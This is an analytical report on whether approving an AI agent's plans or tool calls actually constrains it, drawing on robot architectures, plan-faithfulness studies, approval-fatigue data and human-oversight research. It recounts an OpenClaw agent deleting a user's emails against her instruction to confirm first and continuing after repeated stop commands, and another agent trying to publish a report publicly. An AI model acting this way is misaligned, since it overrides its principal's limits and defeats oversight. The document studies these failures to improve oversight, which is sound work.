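Some designs of the 1990s had no such division. Bonasso and colleagues compared 3T with Soar, an architecture for intelligent agents that researchers had connected to sensors and motors. Soar used one mechanism for everything 3T divided among three layers, and it had no fixed format for describing a task. Guardian, another system in their comparison, used one mechanism for both planning and sequencing. For approval, it matters whether separate software has to execute the plan, and robots differed in this too.

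Even in 3T, approving a step left much undecided, because the sequencer chose among methods, arms and attachment points during the run, and the planner could change the later steps. The approval did limit the robot to a set of behaviours that programmers had written in advance.

The layers also confined new behaviour to the planner, which could arrange routine tasks in a new order for a wider purpose. According to Bonasso and colleagues, the sequencer could handle routine situations but could not look far enough ahead to do this. A person who had checked the plan had therefore seen what was new in the robot's behaviour, until the planner changed the plan.

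A language-model agent can do something new at any tool call. For example, one agent tried to publish a report on a public site after an upload failed. No stored procedure for uploading reports would have included that step.

### Limits that the harness enforces

Language-model agents do have one fixed layer, the harness, whose permissions apply whatever the model writes. Luo and Leon-Garcia describe several recent systems that add more limits outside the model. AgentBound enforces access rules on the servers that connect agents to outside tools. Sandlock restricts the files, network connections and operating-system functions available to code that an agent runs. Nvidia's OpenShell runs the whole agent in a sandbox and controls its access to credentials.

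The tools in an agent's harness correspond roughly to a robot's skills, and the comparison works better when the tools are narrow. If an agent can only search an inbox, label messages and save drafts, no plan it writes can lead to a deletion. A shell can run almost any program, so a reviewer who knows that an agent has one still knows very little about what the agent might do.

Agents can also have something like 3T's stored procedures. Zhou and colleagues describe documents in which developers write procedures and conventions for an agent to reuse. Without them, a model tends to work out a long procedure from scratch each time, with varying results. But the model reads such a document as text and decides how to apply it, whereas 3T's sequencer executed its procedures directly.

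The harness therefore does limit the agent, but these limits usually come from the project's settings, the user's earlier permissions and the agent's credentials, not from the approved plan. Suppose one plan deletes only local branches and another also deletes branches on the server. If the agent's credentials allow both, choosing the first plan changes the text in the context, but the agent can still delete branches on the server.

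### A rule that existed only as text

The same weakness affects an instruction to ask before acting. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of superintelligence alignment and safety research at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her inbox (Fortune, 2026). Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* reports that Yue had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

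Her real inbox was much larger. Yue believes that its size triggered compaction, the summarising of older messages, and that this removed her instruction. The agent then archived or trashed hundreds of emails. Screenshots on Willison's weblog show her telling it three times to stop between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m. while it continued to run commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and shut down its processes there.

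Her explanation may be incomplete. When Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered the rule, it said that it did and that it had broken the rule. This is weak evidence against her explanation, because her question had restated the rule. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* adds that she had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" she could find, but was unsure whether she had missed one. All these accounts rest on Yue's own posts and screenshots.

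Nothing outside the model prevented the deletions, whether the model lost the instruction or failed to follow it. If the harness had required approval for each deletion, the agent would have had to stop in either case. The agent tried to fix the problem by writing a rule in a memory file that it must show the plan and get explicit approval before executing it. A rule in a file may survive compaction, but the model still has to follow it.

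The same can happen to an approved plan on a long job. Compaction may remove a condition the user added, such as "leave anything from my lawyer", but keep the general aim of clearing the inbox. The agent would then be working from a plan the user never approved.

### How often agents follow their plans

Agents also depart from plans that are still in their context. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had a model write a plan, then gave the plan to the same model in an ordinary agent loop that did not enforce it. They tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B on simulated household tasks, two collections of web tasks, and bugs in real software. They ran each test three times.

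A program counted a run as faithful if the agent completed, in the planned order, every step the program could check. The agent could take other actions between steps. The table gives the percentage of faithful runs as a range across the three models.

| Tasks | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household (ALFWorld) | 22–27 | 37–50 | 5–21 | 0–1 |
| Web (Mind2Web) | 28–45 | 25–39 | 13–31 | 9–13 |
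| Web (WebArena) | 42–68 | 59–69 | 40–64 | 18–52 |
| Software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 12–25 | 13–26 | 4–16 | 6–21 |

In their abstract, Oota and colleagues give a range of 22–45% for three of the four collections, but their detailed results include the 12% shown here, which was Gemma's rate on software bugs.

Part of the decline with length occurs because longer plans have more steps that can fail. An agent that carried out each step with 80% probability would complete a five-step plan about 33% of the time and a nine-step plan about 13% of the time. The decline still matters to users because approving one plan saves the most prompts on long jobs, where the agent is least likely to do everything in the plan.

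These percentages don't measure how often an agent exceeds what a user has approved. The checking program failed runs that skipped an unnecessary step, which few users would mind. It also passed runs that completed the plan but did something unplanned, which might matter a great deal. For example, if the plan was to list old branches and delete the local ones, an agent that also deleted the remote ones could still have passed.

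It can also be hard to tell whether an agent has followed a plan. Oota and colleagues had two people judge 100 of the household runs. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, the program's agreement with each person was 0.31 and 0.34, and the two people's agreement with each other was only 0.35. Users may have the same difficulty when they judge an agent's work against its plan.

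Developers often supply a general plan themselves. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) examined 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a software-repair program, with four models: GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, edit the code, and test the result. Liu and colleagues call such a plan "only *advisory*" because nothing enforces it.

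They scored each run's compliance as

PC = (PPC × POC × PPF)^(1/3).

PPC is the share of the plan's phases that the agent carried out at least once, and POC is the share that it began in the right order. PPF falls when the agent does kinds of work that aren't in the plan. An agent can get a PC that looks fairly high despite a serious omission. For example, an agent that found the code, edited it and submitted the result without writing or running any test would score 0.5 on PPC, 0.5 on POC and 1 on PPF, for a PC of 0.63.

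Liu and colleagues repeated the plan in the context every five steps. Compliance rose for DeepSeek-V3 and stayed about the same for the others, while all four models fixed more bugs. Even with these reminders, average compliance scores ranged from 0.42 for DeepSeek-R1's failed runs to 0.92 for Devstral-small's successful ones. Repeating the plan helps, but agents can't be departing from it only because it fades from the context.

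Models also depart from plans because they learn ways of working during training. When the plan moved the reproduction test to after the edit, Devstral-small still tended to write the test first. When the plan left out reproduction, both Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini often did it anyway. Under that plan, nearly half the kinds of activity in Devstral-small's successful runs were unplanned.

This is a particular problem for people who edit plans. They usually edit a line because the agent proposed something they didn't want, so the new line is likely to conflict with what the model would do by default. A model that reliably follows its own plans may therefore not follow a user's corrections as well.

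Departing from the plan sometimes helped. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction test on easier bugs, where the description already pointed to the fault. Without any plan, each model fixed between 11 and 34 bugs that it had missed with the standard plan, although repeated runs suggested that many of these fixes were due to chance. In the cases Liu and colleagues inspected, the plan required a reproduction test, and the agent wrote a faulty one and then kept changing the code to satisfy it.

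But every model fixed fewer bugs overall without the plan, including models that had followed it poorly. A plan clearly influences the agent but doesn't constrain it. Approving a plan therefore makes the agent more likely to follow it, which is useful when mistakes do little harm. Approval is a poor basis for giving an agent access to anything whose loss would seriously harm the user.

Nobody reviewed the plans in either study, and a model might follow a plan more closely if the context recorded that the user had approved it. Neither study included the strongest models of 2026. Liu and colleagues also found that compliance was 13% lower on average in a harder set of bugs, but they based that comparison on only 31 of them.

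### Designs that make the plan binding

The smallest change is to have a second model compare the agent's actions with its plan. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) includes instructions for such a judge. The judge finds the first plan in the record of a run, notes any later revisions, and checks the tool calls against them step by step. An omitted step counts as a failure even if the final result is good. Liu and colleagues object that such judgments are expensive and may be unstable. If a harness ran the judge while the agent worked, approving a plan would guarantee some chance of detecting departures from it, and the agent would keep nearly all its freedom.

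Other designs give planning and acting to different models. Liu and colleagues cite two, Plan-and-Act and EAGLET, whose developers wanted better results on long tasks. A second model doesn't make the plan binding if it merely receives the plan as text, because it can still choose any call that the harness permits. The harness has to restrict what the acting model receives, for example by passing on one approved step at a time with only the tools for that step. If the approved step were "list the branches", an acting model that misread it couldn't delete anything, because it would have no tool for deletion. But if the model discovered something that called for a different tool, it would have to go back to the planner.

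Ordinary software can control an agent's steps even when one model both plans and acts, as it did in some of Oota and colleagues' tests. In one version, the model wrote a complete plan and the software followed it without revision. In another, the model could revise the remaining steps after each one. A third divided the task into subgoals and sent them to separate workers in a fixed order. In these versions, the software did part of the job of 3T's sequencer, including keeping track of the current step, which also matters when a person takes over partway.

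Oota and colleagues did not apply their checking program to these runs because they treated them as faithful to the planned order by design. This guarantee is narrow because the software controls when each step starts, but the model still chooses the calls within it. A fixed order also does not ensure that the agent finishes. In the household tasks, the version with subgoals completed every step in only 30–41% of cases before reaching its action limit.

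When the agent had to follow a complete plan without revising it, it succeeded at least as often as it did with an unenforced plan in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task collection, though some of the differences were small. In the household tasks, the agent succeeded 52–56% of the time with a fixed plan and 55–66% with one it could revise. A person who wants the agent to follow exactly what they approved gives up those extra successes, unless they're willing to approve each revision.

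In one of the largest improvements in the study, DeepSeek's success rate in the household tasks rose from 48% with an unenforced plan to 92% with a version that carried out several candidate plans and kept the best result. This has little bearing on approval because it relies on a simulation that the software can restart. An agent clearing a real inbox can't carry out several plans and then choose among the results.

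### Plans as programs and fixed workflows

A plan binds an agent more tightly if it is a program and an interpreter runs only that program. The model must then choose its actions in advance, as in ReWOO, which Liu and colleagues describe as an extreme version of planning. For the old branches, the program might list the local branches, select those whose work is already in the main version, and delete them. A reviewer could see that the program never contacts the server, and the interpreter would prevent the agent from contacting it.

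Like a written plan, the program would not include the branch names at first, but it could pause after listing the branches and show them to the reviewer. The guarantee would be weaker if the program used a model to decide which branches looked finished, because nobody can check that decision by reading the code.

The agent also loses the ability to improvise. If the server is unavailable or a branch has an unexpected status, the program must either follow an alternative already written into it or stop. Stopping is often the right response to a surprise during a deletion, but it would be a nuisance in research or debugging, where most of the work is responding to surprises. Reviewers also have to understand the program, which is difficult enough that Magentic-UI's designers kept plans in ordinary language.

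In a fixed workflow, developers write the sequence of steps and use a model only for certain ones, such as reading an invoice or drafting a reply. Luo and Leon-Garcia cite a language for describing agent workflows that developers can compile once and run from several programming languages. An organisation can review the workflow before anyone uses it, and approving it guarantees that each job will follow one of its routes, although the model may still misread the invoice.

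Robots illustrate both the benefits and the drawback. Jiang, Walker and colleagues (2018) argue in *LAAIR* that a planner at the top, as in 3T, makes it hard for a robot to respond quickly to people while it pursues a goal. They replaced it at the top with a state machine, a fixed diagram of situations and what the robot should do in each. The state machine started skills directly for tasks with a known series of steps, and passed a goal to the planner when a request was too open-ended.

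People could always trace the robot's behaviour to some part of the state machine, because it remained in control. It could also interrupt the other layers. The household robot constantly ran a skill that detected a tap on the wrist, so that a person could give the robot a new task. Yue's messages could not interrupt OpenClaw in a similar way, and she had to shut down its processes to stop it.

The household robot accepted commands for 32 types of task, in a fixed grammar. Users could combine the tasks in any order, but they couldn't ask for anything else. People use language-model agents largely because the agents don't have this restriction.

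Some newer robots pair a reasoning model, which chooses the next step, with an action model, which turns that step into movement. A person can approve each instruction before it reaches the action model. Approval guarantees which instruction the action model receives, but not how the model will carry it out. The action model has no library of procedures to inspect, so someone who approves "clear the table" has to predict from past trials what will happen to a half-full glass. Such a robot can attempt tasks for which nobody wrote a procedure, but people who need firm limits on its speed, force or reach have to put them in the control software, which takes away some of that freedom.

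### Turning part of the plan into permissions

A user may need only the consequential parts of a plan to be binding, such as what the agent deletes, sends or buys. In many jobs, the order in which it reads files matters little. The harness could turn the consequential parts into temporary permissions and leave the plan in ordinary language. If the user approved twelve named deletions, the harness would allow only those deletions. The agent could still change the order of its steps, retry a failed command or look for more information.

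AP2's signed constraints already do something similar for purchases. For general work, a person or a model has to translate the plan into rules. If a model does it, the user needs to see the rules, since a mistake would give the agent a permission the user never intended. The method also covers only actions that the harness can recognise, so it works better with narrow tools than with a shell.

Within those limits, it would have helped in Yue's case. Her instruction amounted to permission to read the inbox and make suggestions. A harness that had recorded that permission would have blocked every deletion, however much of the conversation the agent had lost.

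## Do people keep checking when the prompts keep coming?

A harness that requires approval for every deletion in an inbox protects the messages only if somebody reads the requests. An agent clearing a large inbox could make hundreds of requests, so the case for approving tool calls depends on whether people still check the hundredth as closely as the first.

### Three ways to approve quickly

A user may approve a command within a second because fifty earlier prompts have worn down their attention, which is called approval fatigue. Another user may never have read the prompts, perhaps because they were in a hurry or didn't understand the commands. Both are rubber-stamping, which means approving without reviewing, whatever the cause. A user with justified trust may approve just as fast because they recognise the command that runs the project's tests and know it can't damage anything, so reading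 the prompt more slowly wouldn't help.

Approval rates alone can't distinguish careful reviewers from people who approve without reading. Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts in March 2026 and 97% in August. If one prompt in a hundred asked for something the user ought to refuse, a reviewer who made no mistakes would approve 99% of prompts, only one percentage point less than someone who approved everything unread. Both rates are above the reported figures, probably because people also refuse calls for reasons other than danger, such as a clumsy approach. The rise from 93% to 97% doesn't prove growing fatigue either, since the models, the users and the commands that trigger a prompt may all have changed.

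Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but thinks the 97% approval rate suggests that many users approve by reflex. Users don't approve everything by reflex, since they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents.

Two other measurements are more informative. The first is how often people refuse a dangerous command planted among the prompts, which tests whether they are reading, since even someone with justified trust should refuse it. The second is how that rate changes between early and late in a session, which tests for fatigue.

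### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic measured both in its August study. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers thought they were taking part in a coding study, and they knew the vendor was evaluating them but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt never ran anything dangerous.

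The testers refused the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that people approved, while people refused six that the reviewer allowed. The other figures in the table come from subtracting these numbers.

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
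| Automated reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If a refusal from either had been enough to stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943. Adding the person raises the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. People refused only 5% of the commands that the reviewer allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the reviewer's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed, instead of six. The commands that the reviewer missed seem to have been hard for people too.

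This calculation applies to people who see every prompt, as the testers did. People might be more attentive if a harness sent them only a few doubtful calls. The study didn't test that arrangement, which would also require the reviewer to detect when its own judgements are uncertain.

The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's stayed flat. This is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue explains only a small part of the failure. If the testers had kept their early catch rate throughout, they would have refused about 179 commands instead of 143 and still approved about 870. They may have missed the rest because they had a habit of approving from earlier work, did not understand the commands, or thought nothing in a test environment could matter.

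The last possibility limits how far the result applies elsewhere. The testers had no code of their own at risk, and approving quickly may have seemed a sensible way to finish the assigned task. A developer guarding a production database has more to lose and knows the system better. But knowing about the evaluation might have made the testers more careful, so the bias could also be in the opposite direction.

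Every planted fault was also a clearly dangerous command, which suits an automated reviewer. Many real mistakes look routine, and recognizing them depends on knowing what the user meant. An earlier version of the same reviewer missed 17% of real overeager actions. Anthropic doesn't say how often the testers refused harmless commands, or whether the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random. If the longest sessions came from faster or less careful testers, part of the decline would reflect differences between testers.

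Anthropic also has an interest in the result. These limits are unlikely to account for a gap as wide as 13.6% to 89% when the fault is an obviously dangerous command. But the human figure is a much weaker guide to what careful people do with their own systems.

### What developers report about themselves

Many developers say they approve actions in their own work without looking closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents, about half of them daily. Asked about seven types of action, 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services.

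Developers who reviewed code carefully weren't clearly more careful about approving actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Reviewing the code later can't replace reviewing the actions, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code.

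Knowing about the dangers didn't help either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This gives little reason to think warnings would help, though it doesn't show that hearing about incidents makes people careless. Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what changed in a file, were less likely to approve sensitive actions without reading them. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

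These are self-reports, and some of the habits they describe may be reasonable. A developer whose agent runs in a sandbox has less reason to study each network request. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, found similar variation in 18 interviews and a survey of 115 practitioners. How closely people checked depended on their trust in the agent, the importance of the task, time pressure and the possible consequences. The same person may therefore approve a prompt unread before a deadline that they would otherwise have read carefully.

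### How people avoid being asked

Users can also stop the prompts from appearing. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt, and that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It also reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which permit nearly as much. It is unclear whether those two figures are shares of all active users or only of those with rules.

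About 62% of users had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks off. At Gusto, the tedium of approving prompts was pushing engineers towards bypassing the checks altogether.

Users may have good reason to stop a prompt from appearing again, as when they trust the command that runs their tests and allow only that. But Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may reflect fatigue. If a harness offers "don't ask again", a tired user can grant a lasting permission with one careless answer.

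Some people who turn off prompts seem to keep supervising by monitoring the agent instead of approving its actions. Wu and colleagues cite an analysis of millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users allowed automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often.

If frequent prompts lead people to switch off manual approval, what happens afterwards is also an effect of the prompts. An organisation that compares manual approval with an automated reviewer should therefore count the sessions in which employees were supposed to be using manual approval but had switched it off.

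### When more prompts catch less

If each prompt uses up some attention, asking about more actions could let more danger through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, works this out in a simulation. An automated guard gives each action a risk score, allows those below a threshold and sends the rest to a reviewer. The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

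where ℓ is the number of actions already sent for review and C is the number the reviewer can handle before tiring. With C set at 25, the reviewer catches everything at first. The chance is down to 60% when ℓ reaches 45, and from 65 onwards it stays at 20%.

When the guard sends a larger share of actions for review, it allows fewer dangerous ones on its own. But the reviewer also sees more harmless actions, so their attention is more likely to have declined by the time a dangerous one arrives. Extra review reduces harm at first, but past some point the added fatigue causes more harm than the review prevents.

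| Reviews before fatigue begins (C) | Safest share to send for review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed when the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan says this is a model, not a human experiment. The reversal follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which he didn't fit to data from real reviewers. His 125 coding actions were deliberately difficult, and 83 of them counted as dangerous. In ordinary work, where few actions are dangerous, the best share to send to reviewers would probably be much lower than 64%.

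The model also assumes that the reviewer is perfect at the start. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% early in a session, so their catch rate had much less room to fall. For people like them, finding out why they miss so much when they are fresh would help more than shortening the queue.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 people, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and payments. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven went beyond what the user had asked, for instance by reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

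One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and left each participant to decide on the other ten, including all seven that overreached. The third group set rules beforehand for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

| | Every action | Model sorts first | User's own rules |
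|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Total time spent on decisions and rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 didn't make people catch more, which suggests that a shorter queue isn't enough by itself. This doesn't rule out fatigue, since 18 prompts in a couple of minutes may be too few to tire anyone.

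The users' own rules did worst, mainly because people rarely used them to decide anything in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions they were asked about. Yan describes this as a gap between expressing a preference and committing to a rule. Assignment was not fully random, because she later recruited extra people for this group alone. Some of the actions may also have been welcome, since nearly everyone approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so feeling in control is a poor guide to how well an approval system protects people.

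Her participants blocked far more than Anthropic's testers did. But her participants had nothing else to do, read plain-language descriptions, and saw an overreaching action in more than a third of their decisions. The testers were busy coding and saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. Any of these differences could explain much of the gap.

### What happened with security warnings

Computer security researchers studied habituation, the tendency to respond less to a signal as it repeats, long before coding agents existed. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (Ebert et al., 2023) describes a brain-imaging study in which the response to a warning had already weakened by the second showing and kept falling with repetition. It also reports that people who learn to ignore warnings in one program may ignore similar ones elsewhere. That would fit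 the low catch rate of Anthropic's testers early in their sessions, if they had already clicked through many prompts at work.

The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. According to *A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy* (2026), Busse and colleagues repeated a habituation experiment in a 2019 study but apparently couldn't reproduce the original data. They had added a payment and used a different statistical test, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

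Results from field studies are more hopeful. *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation* (2020) reviews research that measured reactions to warnings at scale in realistic settings, and reports that people heeded them around 75–90% of the time. In one comparison of designs, 79% of participants turned back at a warning that covered the page and interrupted them, compared with 13% for a warning displayed alongside the content. All the major browsers adopted the interrupting design.

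Approval prompts interrupt people too, so interruption alone can't explain why people heed browser warnings. A browser warning normally appears because the software has reason to suspect a site, and most people see few of them. Many approval prompts appear only because a type of command needs permission. Leaving a suspicious site is usually a small inconvenience, while refusing a tool call can delay work the user wants done. Approval prompts would be more like the warnings people heed if they were rarer and appeared only when something looked wrong.

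Changing a warning's appearance also helps. *APOLLO* (2024), which presents a tool for explaining suspicious emails, cites evidence that people habituate less to warnings whose design varies than to fixed ones. It reports no known browser or email program that used varying warnings for phishing at the time. Variation may make someone look at a prompt again, but it won't help them understand a command they couldn't interpret the first time.

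### The claim that oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, think fatigue during a session is only part of the problem. A person who oversees an agent has to know the subject, follow what the agent has done and reason critically about its next step. But the agent produces more text and actions than anyone can follow, and the person is usually trying to do their own work too. Because most steps need no correction, the person starts to monitor passively and loses track of the situation. Over months, they may also lose the skills they no longer practise.

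The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that the more a machine can do, the less prepared its operator is for the rare case that needs a person. She called this an irony of automation. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer".

If developers use users' approvals as evidence of success when training or evaluating an agent, hasty approvals count as much as careful ones. Training could then favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make careful review even less likely.

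This is a position paper, and the evidence varies across the steps of its argument. Anthropic's study provides evidence of a decline within a session, though a night's rest might reverse it. The argument about lost skills draws on research into other kinds of automation and on early studies of generative AI. Testing it for coding agents would require following the same developers for months. Mitchell and colleagues present the feedback loop as a risk and give no example of a system in which it has developed.

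Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks for permission to act, often in the middle of a plan that is hard to follow. They answer the objection that better-aligned models will need less oversight by saying that perfect agents are unrealistic, partly because users' needs can conflict. Better models could even make it harder for reviewers to stay attentive, since a reviewer who sees one bad action in ten thousand has less reason to expect another.

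### Remedies and how well they have done in tests

Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to both software and working practices, some of which deliberately slow approval. For a high-stakes decision, the software could ask users to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or to state what assumption their approval rests on. These steps make it difficult to approve without thinking, but people would soon resent them on every test run, and early evidence suggests that users like systems less when the systems discourage overreliance.

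Other approaches reduce the number of decisions people have to make. Software can check properties that need no judgment, and the agent can finish a logical unit of work before presenting it for review. NASA's engineers wanted to group robot tasks for much the same reason. Batching works only for actions that people can still undo when they review them.

Showing people better information has been tested most directly. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reports that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which such a prompt would mislead even an attentive reader. A user asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoice rows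 into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, so nothing in the request reveals the violation.

In one study, 80 unpaid volunteers each had 12 decisions to make, half of them about actions that broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four prompts.

| What the prompt showed | Violations approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median decision time |
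|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The result in the last row is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the new arrangement reduced approvals of violations by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the true effect could plausibly be anything from a reduction of about 20 points to an increase of about four.

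The experiment helps to separate ignorance from fatigue. Volunteers who saw the short description approved more than half the violations, although they made only 12 decisions and had little time to tire. Part of what looks like rubber-stamping may therefore come from prompts that leave out what people need to know.

The fuller prompts took about twice as long, and volunteers found them more demanding. Fifty decisions at 33 seconds each would take nearly half an hour, so this kind of review suits a few important actions better than every tool call. Hossain and colleagues also cite research by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues in which a display helped people find an agent's errors faster but made them more confident when they were wrong. The summary also has to be correct. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitoring software detected 89.2% of violations, so a prompt built on it would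 sometimes omit the consequence that mattered.

Organisations could also plant known errors to check whether reviewers are paying attention, as Anthropic's vendor did. This would help them interpret the rejection rates that IMDA suggests tracking, because a reviewer who approves 99% of real requests but catches nearly every planted error probably has good reason to trust the agent. The harness must not run planted commands, even if a reviewer approves them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, that employers could use it in performance reviews, and that people may learn to score well without reviewing any better.

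They also recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, and separating the reviewer from whoever benefits when the work goes ahead. A developer working alone with an agent can't easily arrange that separation, because the same person wants the task finished and answers the prompts. Breaks address the decline from 17% to 5%, but Anthropic's testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in their sessions.

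## Do people judge plans better than single actions?

If people miss most dangerous commands even early in a session, they might do better with plans, which are easier to judge because they use ordinary language and cover choices that users care about. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single permission requests. Anthropic takes this gap as a sign that people scrutinise plans more.

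People may well judge plans better than single actions, but a rejection rate doesn't show whether the rejected plans were bad or how many bad plans people approved. The paid testers in Anthropic's study judged only permission prompts, so the study gives no catch rate for plans to compare with the 13.6% for commands.

### Other reasons to reject a plan

A plan covers many actions, so it gives the user more to object to. Suppose a user objects to any single action 3% of the time, and rejects a plan if they object to anything in it. If the objections are independent, they will reject a plan of n actions with probability

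1 − 0.97ⁿ,

which reaches 39% at about 16 actions. Real objections aren't independent and plans leave out many actions, but the calculation shows that a large gap could appear even if people read plans and prompts equally closely.

Users may also reject a plan because they want something different. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched twelve employees of a large technology firm use Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype that lets users edit a plan before the agent starts. Seven of them added preferences during planning. Anthropic doesn't define a rejected plan, but if it counts requests for changes, a user who sends a plan back twice and then accepts the third version has rejected two plans out of three without necessarily finding a mistake.

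Plans are also rarer than permission prompts, so people have less chance to tire of them, and sending one back wastes little effort because the work hasn't begun. Users who ask for a plan may be more engaged from the start, or may have a harder task. Anthropic's percentages don't separate the effects of these factors from the effect of closer reading.

### When a plan looks right but isn't

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gave 248 people recruited online six everyday tasks in a simulation. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, wrote a plan for each task and then turned each main step into one action. Three of the plans were correct and three had flaws, which made it possible to test whether people could tell good plans from bad ones.

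A study by He and colleagues randomly divided people into four groups. One group reviewed nothing, another could edit the plan, a third checked each action, and the fourth did both. People who checked actions could accept the agent's choice, comment on it or replace it. Everyone said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

The table shows how often people trusted the original plan and how often each group ended with a correct outcome. The trust figures come from the two groups that couldn't edit the plan.

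| Task | Original plan | Trusted it | No review | Plan only | Actions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | Flawed | 84% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 84% | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Television repair | Flawed | 94% | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Alarms | Correct | 95% | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Flights | Correct | 86% | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
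| Trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |

People trusted the flawed plans as often as the correct ones, 87% of the time on average. Letting people edit the plan didn't help. In those groups too, only 7–27% judged the three risky plans correctly.

Some of this trust was reasonable. He and colleagues counted it as a mistake to trust any plan they had rated below the top grade, but the flawed plan for the credit card payment still led to a correct outcome 78% of the time without any review. Trust was more clearly misplaced in the currency task, where 84% of people trusted a plan that put both trades in one step. The software performed only one action per step, so it always left out a trade.

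Even there, the flaw was unusual because people had to remember a rule about the software to see it. The plan included both trades, so its meaning was right. Someone who forgot the rule, which a tutorial had explained, might still notice a plan that converted the wrong currency.

People also made correct plans worse. In the alarm task, those who could edit only the plan lowered its average quality from 5.0 to 4.3 out of 5, and correct outcomes fell from 95% to 75%. Some of the plans that Claude Code's users reject may also have been fine, so a high rejection rate may partly reflect users' mistakes.

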